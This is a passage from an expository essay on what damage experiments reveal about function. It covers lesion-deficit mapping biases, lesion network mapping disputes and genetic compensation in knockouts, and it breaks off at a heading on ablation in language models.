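$$\frac{P(T_2 \mid D)}{P(T_1 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T_2)}{P(D \mid T_1)} \times \frac{P(T_2)}{P(T_1)}$$

From Plunkett and Bandelow's damaged networks he estimates $P(D \mid T_1)$, the chance that two copies picked at random show the two opposite deficits, at about 1.3 in a million. To estimate $P(D \mid T_2)$, one would have to damage a network with two separate routes in the same way. If the result were 13 in a million, a double dissociation would multiply the odds of two mechanisms over one by ten. Someone who had thought two mechanisms 20 times less likely than one would now think them half as likely, so the evidence would support $T_2$ but $T_1$ would still be more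 probable.

This calculation overstates the evidence from double dissociation, because researchers see many people with brain damage and publish the striking cases. With enough patients, a pair with opposite deficits will probably turn up whichever theory is true, as it did among the 13,720 networks, so finding one favours neither theory by much. The frequency of each deficit would be more informative. The single-mechanism network lost irregular verbs alone 126 times as often as regular verbs alone, and Plunkett and Bandelow suggested that damage to two separate mechanisms would produce a more even balance.

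The psychologist Nick Chater also rejects double dissociation as a general method for discovering the structure of the mind, but he thinks particular deficits can be informative even when they dissociate in only one direction. For example, some patients with phonological dyslexia can read familiar words but have trouble with invented ones such as "slint". Certain network models of reading have difficulty producing this pattern, so the pattern is evidence against those models even if no one finds a patient with the reverse.

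## How patterns of brain damage shift the apparent site

Studying groups of patients, as Fellows recommends, stops one person's peculiarities from deciding the result, but it does not remove the effects of what the patients' injuries have in common. Many of these patients have had strokes, and a blocked artery kills tissue in the region it supplies. Areas that share an artery therefore tend to die together, even if they do unrelated jobs. This threatens the second premise of the localization inference, that the damage removed only X.

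### Mapping a deficit voxel by voxel

The standard way to combine many patients is voxel-based lesion mapping. A voxel is the three-dimensional counterpart of a pixel, here a cube of brain perhaps 2 mm across. Researchers proceed as follows:

1. They scan each patient and mark the damaged tissue.
2. They adjust every scan to fit a standard template, so that a given voxel falls in roughly the same anatomical place in everyone.
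3. At each voxel, they compare the patients who have damage there with those who do not, and test whether the deficit is more common in the damaged group.
4. They tighten the threshold for statistical significance, because tens of thousands of tests will produce many false alarms.
5. They take the voxels that pass as the site whose damage causes the deficit.

The weak point is step 3, because the test at one voxel takes no account of damage at any other. That would do no harm if damage at any two voxels, $i$ and $j$, were independent:

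$$P(\text{damage at } i \text{ and } j) = P(\text{damage at } i) \times P(\text{damage at } j)$$

If 10 per cent of patients have damage at one voxel and 10 per cent have damage at another, 1 per cent would have damage at both if the two were independent. For two voxels supplied by the same branch of an artery, the figure could be close to 10 per cent.

### A harmless area with the higher score

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, give an example with two areas. Damage to any part of area A disrupts a function that does not depend on area B. The strokes that hit A damage a different part of it in each patient, but they nearly always damage the same part of B.

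Suppose, for example, that A consists of four voxels and B of one, and that 20 of 40 patients have the deficit. Each of those 20 has lost B and one voxel of A, and each voxel of A is lost in five of them. The other 20 patients have an intact A, but two of them have lost B.

| Voxel tested | Deficit among patients with damage there | Deficit among the rest | Chance of so strong a link if damage and deficit were unrelated |
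|---|---|---|---|
| Any one voxel of A | 5 of 5 | 15 of 35 | about 1 in 40 |
| B | 20 of 22 | 0 of 18 | about 1 in 600 million |

Losing any voxel of A always causes the deficit, but each voxel is damaged in only 5 of the 20 patients who have the deficit. The other 15 count as evidence against that voxel. Once the researchers tighten the threshold to correct for thousands of tests, only B will appear on the map.

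### 90,469 known answers

To measure the error in practice, Mah and colleagues combined real lesions with invented deficits. They invented the deficits so that they could check the map against a known true site, which for a real deficit is what lesion mapping is meant to find. The lesions came from scans of 581 stroke patients at University College London Hospitals, and the team mirrored them all onto one hemisphere.

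The researchers picked a voxel and treated it as the only site of an imaginary function. Every patient whose lesion included that voxel counted as having the deficit, and everyone else counted as normal. They then ran the usual test at every voxel and measured the distance from the chosen voxel to the centre of the significant cluster. They repeated this for each of the 90,469 voxels that were damaged in at least four patients.

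The average error was 15.7 mm (standard deviation 9.15 mm), which is enough to put a function in the wrong lobe. The errors followed the arteries, whereas random collateral damage would have produced errors in no consistent direction. Sites in the cortex appeared shifted towards the deep white matter, and sites in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes appeared shifted towards the middle cerebral artery and its branches.

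One could object to measuring from the centre of the cluster, because in these simulations the true voxel matches the deficit perfectly. It therefore always belongs to the cluster, and no other voxel can score higher. Mah and colleagues reply that researchers commonly report the centre, and that conventional significance tests give no reason to prefer one significant voxel to another.

Their next simulations answer the objection better. In these, the function depended on a whole Brodmann area, one of the regions in a standard anatomical map of the cortex. Damage to at least a fifth of the area, including the white matter just beneath it, caused the deficit with 90 per cent probability. The average error was 15.9 mm measured from the centre of the cluster and 15.2 mm measured from its highest-scoring voxel. When they varied the amount of damage needed from 5 to 60 per cent of the area, the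 error averaged 13.6 mm. Even these figures may overstate the problem, since they are distances to the middle of the true area, and a peak can lie well inside a large area but some way from its middle.

When a function depends on two brain regions, a lesion map can centre on a third. Patients with visuospatial neglect ignore things on one side of space, and researchers have disagreed about which damage causes this. Some evidence pointed to area 39, in the parietal lobe, and area 44, in the frontal lobe, but another lesion study pointed to the superior temporal gyrus. Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit that occurred 90 per cent of the time when a fifth of either area 39 or area 44 was damaged. The resulting map centred on the superior temporal gyrus, which had no role in the simulation. They conclude that the other study could have got its result even if areas 39 and 44 were the true sites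 of neglect, though they do not claim that they are.

They repeated the exercise with areas 37 and 38, two candidate sites for naming pictures. The map was again centred outside both areas. It was also strongly biased towards area 38, the smaller one, probably because damage close to the middle cerebral artery varies less from patient to patient.

### Why more patients do not help

Xu, Jha and Nachev (2018), in *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping*, compare two imaginary situations. In the first, a disease destroys single voxels at random, and maps of its effects improve as the number of patients grows, even for functions that depend on several areas. In the second, each function depends on a single voxel but the patients have ordinary strokes, and the map puts functions in the wrong place however many patients there are.

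The difference is between random error, which averages out, and bias, which does not. If $b$ is the bias, $\sigma$ the random error that each patient contributes and $n$ the number of patients, then

$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

With a bias of 15 mm and a random error of 30 mm per patient, the typical error for 25 patients is 16.2 mm. With 2,500 patients it falls only to 15.0 mm, although the result will look far more certain.

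Replication won't reveal this error either, because a second team's patients will have arteries laid out in much the same way. The second team's map will shift in the same direction, and the agreement between the teams will look like confirmation.

Many researchers adjust their results for the total size of each lesion. Mah and colleagues think this makes the error in location worse. Lesions that reach the cortex tend to be larger than those confined to deeper tissue, so the adjustment biases the results against cortical areas.

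### Analysing the whole pattern of damage

Their own remedy is to analyse all the voxels together. They used a linear support vector machine, an algorithm that learns from examples to sort cases into two groups. It assigns a weight $w_v$ to each voxel $v$ and predicts a deficit if the weights of a patient's damaged voxels add up to more than some threshold $\theta$:

$$\sum_v w_v x_v > \theta$$

where $x_v$ is 1 if the patient has damage at $v$ and 0 otherwise. In the example with 40 patients, a rule that uses only B gets two of them wrong, and a rule that gives equal weight to the four voxels of A gets them all right. Training can therefore favour A, which no test of single voxels would do.

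Mah and colleagues repeatedly trained the algorithm on 556 patients and tested it on the other 25. In the neglect simulation, it detected 80 per cent of the deficits and correctly classified 97 per cent of the patients without one. For picture naming, the figures were 86 and 95 per cent. The voxels with the largest weights now picked out both true areas for neglect. For picture naming, some displacement remained, but much less than before.

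They warn that such models need hundreds or thousands of patients, and that success with two areas does not guarantee success with more. Other simulations also support this approach. In *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, methods that treated areas separately wrongly identified several areas as involved even when only one was, and adjusting for lesion size did not fix this. Two methods that considered the areas together, one of which used the Shapley value, were consistently more accurate.

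Sperber (2019), in *Rethinking causality and data complexity in brain lesion-behaviour inference*, argues that no algorithm can remove the bias if it does not take into account the causes behind the correlations. The example with 40 patients shows why. Without the two patients who had lost B but kept A, damage to B would coincide exactly with the deficit. A rule that used only B would then be as accurate as one that used A, and the data would give no reason to choose the correct one.

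According to Sperber, the bias might even make damage appear to improve a function. If strokes that damaged one artery's territory usually spared another's, an algorithm could treat the damage as a sign of good performance. The result would resemble the paradoxical lesion effect in Sprague's cats, but without any real improvement. Sperber, who ran simulations on a public collection of lesions, nevertheless concludes that the bias affects the results only slightly and that multivariate mapping is still valuable.

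*Multivariate analysis is sufficient for lesion-behaviour mapping* disputes even the claim that the bias must remain. It uses the mathematics of causal inference to argue that suitable multivariate methods are enough when only one region affects the patients' scores and researchers have no additional clinical data. The single-region condition excludes functions that depend on two areas, for which Mah and colleagues found some of the most misleading maps.

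Multivariate methods also have a drawback. In the simulations of *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion‐Symptom Mapping Analyses* (2026), they matched the true region more closely overall, but voxel-by-voxel tests were more likely to detect at least part of it. According to the paper, researchers who choose voxel-by-voxel tests to avoid missing anything should strictly limit the causal conclusions they draw.

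### From sites to networks

All these methods have difficulty when patients with the same symptom have damage in different places. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* gives the example of amnesia, which can follow damage outside the hippocampus, the structure researchers most closely associate with memory. In 2015 Aaron Boes, Michael Fox and their colleagues introduced lesion network mapping for such cases, reasoning that scattered lesions could cause the same symptom by disrupting the same network.

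The method uses brain scans of healthy people at rest, typically 1,000 of them, and doesn't require measuring the patients' own brain activity. In these scans, researchers calculate how closely activity at the site of a patient's lesion rises and falls with activity everywhere else in the brain, a correlation called functional connectivity. They map these correlations for each lesion, then look for regions connected to most of the lesions, for example to at least 75 per cent of them. More than 200 published studies and at least seven clinical trials had relied on these maps by January 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

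That month van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, reported that the published networks for conditions as different as addiction, migraine, schizophrenia and vertigo looked strikingly alike. They traced the similarity to the arithmetic. Let $C$ be a table of functional connectivity in healthy people, in which row $i$ lists how strongly region $i$ correlates with each region $r$. If each patient $s$ has lost a single region $i_s$, the value of the final map at region $r$ is, apart from a constant,

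$$\text{map}(r) = \sum_s C_{i_s r}$$

The method adds up the rows of $C$ that correspond to the damaged regions, and $C$ is much the same in every study. If the lesions are widely scattered, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which depends only on the healthy people.

Suppose one hub region has a correlation of 0.4 with every other region, and all other pairs of regions have a correlation of 0.2. Ten patients with one disorder have each lost a different non-hub region, and ten patients with another disorder have each lost one of ten other non-hub regions. In each group's map of average connectivity to its lesions, the value is 0.4 at the hub, 0.28 at each region lost by a patient in that group, and 0.2 elsewhere. Both maps peak at the hub, although no patient has damage there and the two groups share no damaged region.

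Van den Heuvel and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. With 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such studies, the map's correlation with the sum of all the rows exceeded 0.62. They also took the lesions from a study of disrupted agency and moved them to random places 1,000 times. The new maps typically correlated with the original at 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how the lesions were randomized. Of 102 published networks they reanalysed, 78 showed a significant trace of the row sums.

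The usual significance threshold offers little protection. Researchers often count a voxel as connected to a lesion if the statistic $t$ is above 7 or below −7. This statistic is the average correlation divided by its standard error, so it grows with the square root of the number of healthy people. With 1,000 people, an average correlation only 0.22 standard deviations from zero is enough. When van den Heuvel and colleagues tried 50 artificial lesions, 64 per cent of voxels passed on average. The method's developers already knew that such choices mattered. In *Reply*, Cohen and Fox (2020) had described both the threshold and the number of healthy people as choices left to researchers.

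The published maps are only partly similar, however. The average correlation between them, ignoring sign, was 0.40, and with a correlation of that size one map accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in another. When lesions cluster in one place, the map reflects the network that place belongs to. Different clusters can therefore produce different maps, though each map still reproduces a pattern already present in the healthy people's scans.

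### The developers' replies

Boes told The Transmitter that researchers already knew about the problem and had ways to deal with it, such as comparing patients with a well-matched group whose maps share the same nonspecific pattern. He also recommended testing whether the maps predict symptoms in new patients, and said that in his laboratory they often improve predictions. Fox thought the most important test was whether the maps help patients. Clinical trials can settle that, but a successful trial would show only that stimulating a target relieves a symptom, not that the map had found the symptom's cause.

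Fox and the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi also reanalysed their own data with the help of neuroimaging statisticians and concluded that the findings were specific to each condition, Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*. Siddiqi said the critics had left out specificity testing, in which researchers compare the map for one symptom with maps from lesions that cause other symptoms. Fox conceded that the developers had never published a clear guide to these steps.

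Van den Heuvel doubts that more testing can help, because every map still comes from a single table. His team argues that a mixture of lesions from other disorders reproduces the row sums, so the specificity test merely compares a map with those sums, whereas the first test compared it with zero. This may not be a fault, since the comparison is meant to remove the general pattern. The team's simulations raise the more serious possibility that regions pass both tests because the lesions lie close together, as stroke lesions can because of the brain's blood supply. The team scored the overlap in each set of artificial lesions from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). Ten per cent of sets with a score of 0.08 produced regions that passed both tests, as did 64 per cent at 0.16 and nearly all above 0.25.

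In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this by moving each set of lesions around the brain at random 10,000 times, preserving the lesions' sizes, shapes and degree of overlap. They kept only regions where the real map exceeded what the randomly placed lesions would produce. This linked lesions that impaired vision to the visual cortex and a structure that relays signals to it, and lesions that caused amnesia to regions including the hippocampus. They found no such region for migraine, for a mixture of lesions from different disorders or for artificial lesions.

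These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the method always gives the same answer. But the migraine data covered only 11 locations, so the test may have had little power to detect an effect. Randomly placed lesions also don't follow the arteries, so using them may not remove the bias that Mah and colleagues described. Van den Heuvel's team had also run a test with random lesions, and 70 of the 78 maps they could check failed. František Váša, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the original critique, told Askham that the truth lies somewhere between the two camps. That fits both sets of results. Some maps contain information about a particular condition, but many published ones may contain very little.

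### The wrong place and the wrong description

In Mah and colleagues' example with two areas, researchers make a statistical error if they attribute a deficit to B when damage to A caused it. If they correctly attribute the deficit to A but then conclude, without further evidence, that A performs the function, they make a conceptual error, the functional localization fallacy.

Better algorithms and more varied lesions can reduce the statistical error, but they cannot correct the conceptual one. If researchers mapped the faults that silenced a thousand damaged radios, even a flawless analysis would identify the power supply as one of the sites. Arteries do not bias the results from Jonas and Kording's microchip, but researchers can still make the conceptual error when interpreting them.

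*Interpreting and validating complexity and causality* distinguishes sites where damage causes a symptom from sites where damage is incidental, such as B. It also covers sites that the lesion spared but that no longer work properly, as in diaschisis. A map of damaged tissue omits these spared sites, although one of them may have performed the function.

Neglect after a stroke deep in the brain may be an example of this. *Spatial neglect after subcortical stroke may reflect cortico-cortical disconnection* raises the possibility that the deep damage causes neglect by cutting connections between areas of the cortex. If so, a map that marked the deep damage would correctly show where damage causes neglect, but it would be a mistake to conclude that spatial attention is located there. However, part of the study's analysis uses lesion network mapping, so the doubts about that method apply here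 too.

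## What a gene knockout shows about a gene

Geneticists can choose which gene to disable and then read the DNA to check the result. This avoids most of the statistical errors that shift the apparent site on a lesion map, but people can still make the same conceptual error. When an animal without gene G also lacks trait T, they readily call G "the gene for T", just as they assign a function to a brain region because damage there removes it.

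A gene usually affects a trait through many steps. The cell copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA) and uses the mRNA to build a protein. A flower's colour or an organ such as the liver depends on many proteins and on conditions outside the cell.

### A difference against a background

Suppose a plant makes red flower pigment in two steps. An enzyme from gene A turns one colourless substance into another, and an enzyme from gene B turns that into the pigment. In one greenhouse, every plant has a working B but some lack a working A. Only the plants with A have red flowers, and the rest have white ones, so a breeder would call A the gene for red. In a second greenhouse, every plant has A but some lack B, so the breeder would call B the gene for red. In a third, no plant has B, so every flower is white whether or not the plant has A.

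A knockout shows what difference a gene makes against one background. Gene A has the same job in all three greenhouses, supplying the first enzyme. Wimsatt's measure D is the difference a part's presence makes to the probability of success, and gene A scores 1 on it in the first greenhouse and 0 in the third.

The environment is part of that background. People with two faulty copies of the PAH gene have phenylketonuria. They cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of most dietary protein, and on an ordinary diet it builds up and damages the developing brain. A diet low in phenylalanine, started soon after birth, prevents most of the damage. The gene's effect on intelligence therefore depends heavily on diet, and its enzyme works mainly in the liver. Other genes may matter too. According to the review *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, the Resilience Project found several people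 who had mutations that normally cause severe inherited disease but did not have the expected severe symptoms.

A single gene can also affect many traits, which geneticists call pleiotropy. Zebrafish without a working upf1 gene have swelling around the heart by day 5 and die by day 10, as El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) report in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*. The gene's protein helps cells destroy faulty mRNA, a task that is not specific to the heart. It also influences the amount of mRNA in fish from the genes for amyloid precursor protein and its relatives, according to *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*. The swelling is a visible result of a general fault, but someone who examined only the heart might call upf1 a heart gene. Wimsatt cites a catalogue of such cases, in which biologists credit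 genes with properties that belong to the surrounding cell.

### When a knockout changes nothing

The opposite error is to conclude that a gene has no function because removing it has no visible effect. This would be easy to do, since about 80 per cent of zebrafish mutants produced by gene editing show no obvious abnormality, according to *Upf3a but not Upf1 mediates the genetic compensation response* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2023). Similarly, baker's yeast has about 6,000 genes and can grow in a rich laboratory medium after losing any one of roughly 5,000 of them.

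Researchers often have not tested the conditions in which the gene matters. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and her colleagues ran 1,144 tests on the yeast deletion strains with various chemicals and stresses, and 97 per cent of the deletions affected growth in at least one test. Xie's laboratory also found that zebrafish without the gene leg1a develop normal livers except in winter.

A knockout may also cause no defect because another gene does the same job. Zebrafish have a close duplicate of leg1a called leg1b. Xie and colleagues found that fish lacking either gene had normal livers, but fish lacking both had small ones. In the embryo, leg1a supplies over 90 per cent of the pair's mRNA, so a researcher who measured only activity would have expected its loss to be serious. *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model* reports the same pattern for bag3 and bag2.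 Disabling bag3 or reducing the activity of bag2 left the fish normal, but doing both caused severe heart and muscle defects.

Genes that are not duplicates of a missing gene may also compensate for its loss. *Facing the Challenges of Neuropeptide Gene Knockouts* describes zebrafish that lacked three genes for brain signalling molecules that help control reproduction. The fish matured and bred normally. Three other genes, some of which stimulate the same reproductive hormone in other fish, were 1.2 to 2.7 times as active as usual. According to the review, this suggests compensation, but conclusive evidence of it in these systems is still lacking.

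In the extreme case, called synthetic lethality, an organism survives the loss of either gene but dies without both. Yeast geneticists look for milder versions of this effect by comparing the growth of a double mutant with the growth they would expect if the two losses acted independently. If $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the growth rates of the single mutants as fractions of the normal rate, and $W_{AB}$ is that of the double mutant, the interaction is

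$$\varepsilon = W_{AB} - W_A W_B$$

Two deletions that reduce growth to 0.9 and 0.8 of normal should together reduce it to 0.72. If the double mutant grows at only 0.4, ε is 0.4 − 0.72 = −0.32. For two deletions that are harmless alone but lethal together, ε is −1.

In 2016 Michael Costanzo and colleagues reported results for more than 23 million yeast double mutants. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, or about one for every 40 mutants. This count includes pairs of mutations that slowed growth as well as pairs that killed the cell. The screen included weakened versions of essential genes, which yeast cannot survive without. Single deletions had not revealed most of these dependencies.

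Synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives losing either of two genes but dies if it loses both, does not show that the genes do the same job. One gene may deal with the damage that follows from losing the other. Similarly, a boat can stay afloat with either a leaking plank or a broken pump but sink with both, though planks and pumps do different things.

Yeast knockout strains may also differ from the original strain by more than the deleted gene. Xie and colleagues cite a survey of about 5,000 deletion strains, most of which had acquired a mutation in one other gene, apparently as an adaptation to the deletion. If so, a strain's healthy growth may reflect the effects of both the deletion and the second mutation.

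### A partial loss that does more harm than a total one

Some of the clearest evidence that an animal can respond to a knockout in ways that hide its effect comes from a gene called egfl7. Its protein is part of the material around the cells that line blood vessels. When researchers reduced production of the protein in zebrafish, frogs and human cells, they saw severe defects in blood vessel formation, yet mice without the gene seemed healthy. Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, investigated this conflict by disabling the gene in two ways in one species.

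To knock out the gene, the researchers deleted four letters of its DNA in zebrafish. This changed how cells read the rest of the gene and created an early stop signal, so they could make at most a fragment of 77 amino acids instead of the full 277-amino-acid protein. Fewer than 5 per cent of the mutants had bleeding in the brain. The others had no obvious blood vessel defects, and mutants grew into fertile adults.

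A knockdown reduces a gene's output without changing the gene. To produce one, the researchers injected embryos with a morpholino, a short synthetic strand that sticks to the mRNA and prevents the cell from reading it. The dose cut the amount of protein by about 80 per cent and caused severe defects. The knockout did less harm, although it probably eliminated the protein entirely.

Poisoning could not be the main cause of the defects, although morpholinos can be poisonous, because the morpholino mostly harmed embryos that still had a normal copy of egfl7. The team injected it into the offspring of parents that each had one normal and one mutant copy of the gene. If poisoning caused the defects, embryos with no normal copy should be affected as often as their siblings, and 32 affected embryos should include about 8 with two normal copies, 16 with one and 8 with none. The actual numbers were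 17, 12 and 3. At half the dose, only one of 42 affected embryos had no normal copy, compared with eight of ten normal-looking embryos.

Rossi and colleagues then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos and found a significant difference in only one, Emilin3a, which shares an important section with the Egfl7 protein. The mutants had over five times as much of it, and two related genes were also more active. None of these increases appeared in the knockdown embryos. When the team injected knockdown embryos with mRNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3, many developed normal circulation. The mutants had apparently compensated for the missing protein by producing more of similar ones. Researchers call a similar effect in language models self-repair.

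The result supports the view that extra Emilins at least partly protect the mutants. Rossi and colleagues expected other genes to be involved too.

### Decaying RNA as the trigger

El-Brolosy and colleagues tested whether a shortage of protein, such as the fish's shortage of Egfl7, triggers the rise in a related gene's activity. In zebrafish and mouse cells, they studied ten mutated genes whose loss made a related gene more active. For six of these genes, they supplied normal mRNA or a working copy of the gene, and the related genes stayed just as active, so a shortage of protein was not the trigger.

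The team suspected the mutant mRNA itself. Cells usually destroy mRNA that has a premature stop signal, a process called nonsense-mediated decay, in which the Upf1 protein has a central role. Several experiments pointed to this decay:

- Some mutations with an early stop signal left the amount of mRNA almost unchanged, and in those fish the related genes did not become more active.
- Disabling upf1 in three kinds of mutant fish reduced the decay of the mutant mRNA and abolished the response.
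- Injecting normal embryos with RNA that lacked its protective cap, and so decayed quickly, produced the response without any mutation. A version that resisted decay did not.

The fourth test removed the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that starts its copying, so the cell made no mutant mRNA to destroy. Expression of the related genes rose little or not at all, and defects appeared that the ordinary mutants had not shown. Fish with no egfl7 gene had pronounced defects in their blood vessels.

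An invented example shows how all these results can fit together. Suppose blood vessels form normally if Egfl7 and the Emilins together supply at least 50 units of some activity, and that they normally supply 40 and 15:

| Intervention | Egfl7 | Emilins | Total | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 15 | 55 | Normal |
| Knockdown by 80% | 8 | 15 | 23 | Defective |
| Mutation whose mRNA decays | 0 | 75 | 75 | Normal |
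| Deletion of the whole gene | 0 | 25 | 25 | Defective |

The second and third rows would lead to opposite conclusions about whether Egfl7 matters. In the intact fish it supplies most of the activity.

The egfl7 gene, however, contains a second gene, mir126b, which produces a microRNA, a short RNA that regulates other genes. Deleting all of egfl7 should delete mir126b too, so some of the defects in those fish may come from the loss of the microRNA. *Tumor-derived miR-126 promotes tumor progression through immune modulation* (2026) recounts a similar, earlier case in mice, in which a knockout killed the embryos and seemed to show that Egfl7 was vital to blood vessels. That knockout had removed both genes. Mice that lack only the microRNA also die as embryos, while mice that lack only Egfl7 survive. Strokes that damage neighbouring brain areas together create the same problem.

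Three other zebrafish genes showed the same pattern as egfl7, which adds to the evidence that decay is the trigger. For example, deleting all of hbegfa slowed blood circulation, but a small mutation in the same gene did not.

### Disputes over the mechanism

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) proposed a rival explanation in the same volume of *Nature*, in *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components*. They argued that the trigger is intact mRNA with a premature stop signal. On their account, a protein called Upf3a binds to this mRNA and recruits other proteins that activate the related genes. Decay would then work against the response by removing the mRNA that starts it.

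The same group later tested the two accounts with the liver genes. The activity of leg1b rises in fish without leg1a, and Xie and colleagues found that this rise depended on Upf3a but not on Upf1. Their result is hard to reconcile with the claim that decay through Upf1 is always the trigger.

Xie, Jakutis and colleagues (2025), in *Induction of a transcriptional adaptation response by RNA destabilization events*, avoided premature stop signals by using an enzyme to cut the normal mRNA of a gene called Actg1 in mouse cells. Fourteen hours later, a related gene, Actg2, had become more active, although the amount of Actg1 protein had not visibly changed. Cutting the RNA was enough to trigger this response without a mutation in the gene. The researchers called the response "like" the one in mutants because the cause might differ. The DNA around Actg2 had become more accessible in the mutants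 but not in these cells.

*Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation* (El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues, February 2026) describes a later step. The team knocked out genes across the whole genome of mouse cells that already had an Actg1 mutation, and found that removing a protein called ILF3 reduced the activity of Actg2 in these cells but not in normal ones. They then studied 84 mutated genes in human cells and found 754 pairs in which mutating one gene seemed to activate another in this way. Most of the activated genes became less active without ILF3. The team warned that individual pairs still need checking, but in the two sets they examined closely, the response disappeared without ILF3 and also without UPF1, the human version of Upf1.

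There is now strong evidence that decay triggers compensation in mouse and human cells. The liver experiments are still evidence against it being the only trigger, and cells may have several ways to compensate. *Repurposing of the enhancer-promoter communication underlies the compensation of Mesp2 by Mesp1* describes a pair of mouse genes that do not fit the decay model. Compensation can also depend on age. In developing human nerve cells, relatives of the amyloid precursor protein gene compensated for its mutation early on, but this was not detected later.

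A spare gene also does not always become more active when its duplicate is disabled. *On Zebrafish Disease Models and Matters of the Heart* describes fish with a disabled smyd1b gene and muscle disease. Increasing the activity of the duplicate gene, smyd1a, cured the fish, but they did not increase it on their own.

### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik suggested a more general problem with knockouts. He studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and thought researchers understood it less as they published more papers, about 10,000 a year. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), he imagined his colleagues trying to repair a broken transistor radio that had about a hundred components, knowing only that the box was supposed to play music.

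They begin by buying many identical working radios and removing parts one at a time. A lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component. The wire connects the radio to a long metal object, which is named the Most Important Component. A student in another laboratory then shows that the metal object is not required but a graphite one is, and names the graphite one the Really Important Component. The two camps argue because some radios need the metal object and others, apparently identical, need the graphite one. Eventually somebody discovers a switch that determines which object a radio needs.

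The objects are presumably aerials for different wavebands. Each is necessary when the switch is in one position and unnecessary when it is in the other. Neither camp's experiments are wrong, because they measured the same parts against different backgrounds, as in the greenhouses.

Gregory used a radio to show that removing one part can be misleading. Lazebnik adds that a complete set of removals may not be enough. He imagines biologists who catalogue a radio's every part, every connection and the effect of removing every combination of parts. They can repair a radio with a burnt component, because it looks different from a good one. But they probably can't repair one whose adjustable components have the wrong settings, since all its parts and connections look normal. An engineer could repair it by calculating from a circuit diagram that gives each component's type and value. Lazebnik wanted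 biologists to develop a similar standard, quantitative language.

One could object that engineers have such diagrams because people designed the radio, and that cells are much more complicated. He answers that a method that works poorly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complicated one. He admits that the story exaggerates the weakness of experiments. His biologists change the colour and length of parts and cut the connections between them, but they never test the signal partway through the radio, although geneticists have long done the equivalent.

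### What geneticists add to a bare knockout

Geneticists know that a single knockout is weak evidence. Balciunas (2018), in *Fish mutant, where is thy phenotype?*, warns that researchers who find the defect they expected are open to confirmation bias, and suggests making a second, independent mutation in the same gene. The same accidental change elsewhere in the DNA is unlikely to accompany both mutations.

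A rescue experiment tests the same premise, that the loss of this gene caused the defect. Researchers put a working copy back and see whether the trait returns. Putting back altered copies can also give evidence about how the gene's protein works. El-Brolosy and colleagues returned various versions of ILF3 to cells without it. Actg2 recovered with the full protein, but much less with versions that lacked either of two kinds of RNA-binding section. Removing a section that pairs ILF3 with certain other proteins made little difference. The rescue showed that ILF3 had to be present and that it probably has to bind RNA.

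But a successful rescue does not prove that the added gene normally performs the function. Replacing a silent radio's power supply brings back the music, although the power supply only provides electricity. A rescue can also succeed with a gene that was not doing the job before, as when emilin mRNA rescued embryos that were short of Egfl7 and extra smyd1a rescued fish without smyd1b.

A conditional knockout removes a gene only in chosen tissues or after a chosen time. *EGFL7 reduces CNS inflammation in mouse* describes one strain that loses Egfl7 only in its blood vessels, and only after the drug tamoxifen is given, but keeps the microRNA inside the gene. Any defect that follows must come from losing the gene in the blood vessels, and can't result from lacking it in the womb. Removing a gene late also gives the animal less time to adjust, though it may still do so, since the response to the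 cutting of Actg1 mRNA took less than a day.

Researchers can also compare several mutations of one gene, called an allelic series. Normally they expect more severe mutations to cause more severe defects, and if that happens it strengthens the link between the gene and the trait. With egfl7 the order broke down:

| Change to egfl7 | Expected protein | Emilin genes | Blood vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
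| Three DNA letters lost | One amino acid missing | No increase | – |
| Four DNA letters lost | At most a short fragment | Clear increase | Mostly normal |
| Whole gene lost | None | Milder increase | Pronounced defects |

The last two changes both deprive the fish of working Egfl7, but their effects are very different. Loss of the protein alone could not explain this, so the researchers looked for something else that differed, such as the mRNA. They would have had no reason to look if they had made only one of these changes.

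Geneticists work out the order in which genes act by comparing double mutants with single ones, a method called epistasis analysis. Suppose gene P switches off gene Q, and Q makes a pigment. An animal without P is always dark, and an animal without Q is always pale. An animal without either is also pale, because it can't make the pigment without Q. The double mutant looks like the mutant for Q, so Q acts later. If Q instead switched off P, and P made the animal pale, the double mutant would be dark.

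When losing either of two genes has the same effect, as with UPF1 and ILF3, researchers cannot tell from the final trait which gene acts first, so they need to measure a step in between. Loss of UPF1 abolished the response and let the mutant mRNA accumulate. Loss of ILF3 also abolished the response, but the mutant mRNA still decayed at about the usual rate, so ILF3 seems to act after the decay.

Those results would also fit if ILF3 belonged to a separate process that Actg2 needs in order to become more active, so El-Brolosy and colleagues needed other evidence to connect ILF3 to the decay. They found more ILF3 attached to RNA from the Actg2 gene in mutant cells than in normal ones. They also used a modified RNA-binding enzyme to bring ILF3 to the RNA of the genes it was thought to activate, and those genes became more active. The knockouts had shown that the response needs ILF3, and this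 experiment showed that bringing ILF3 to the RNA can produce part of the response.

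## What ablation shows in a language model

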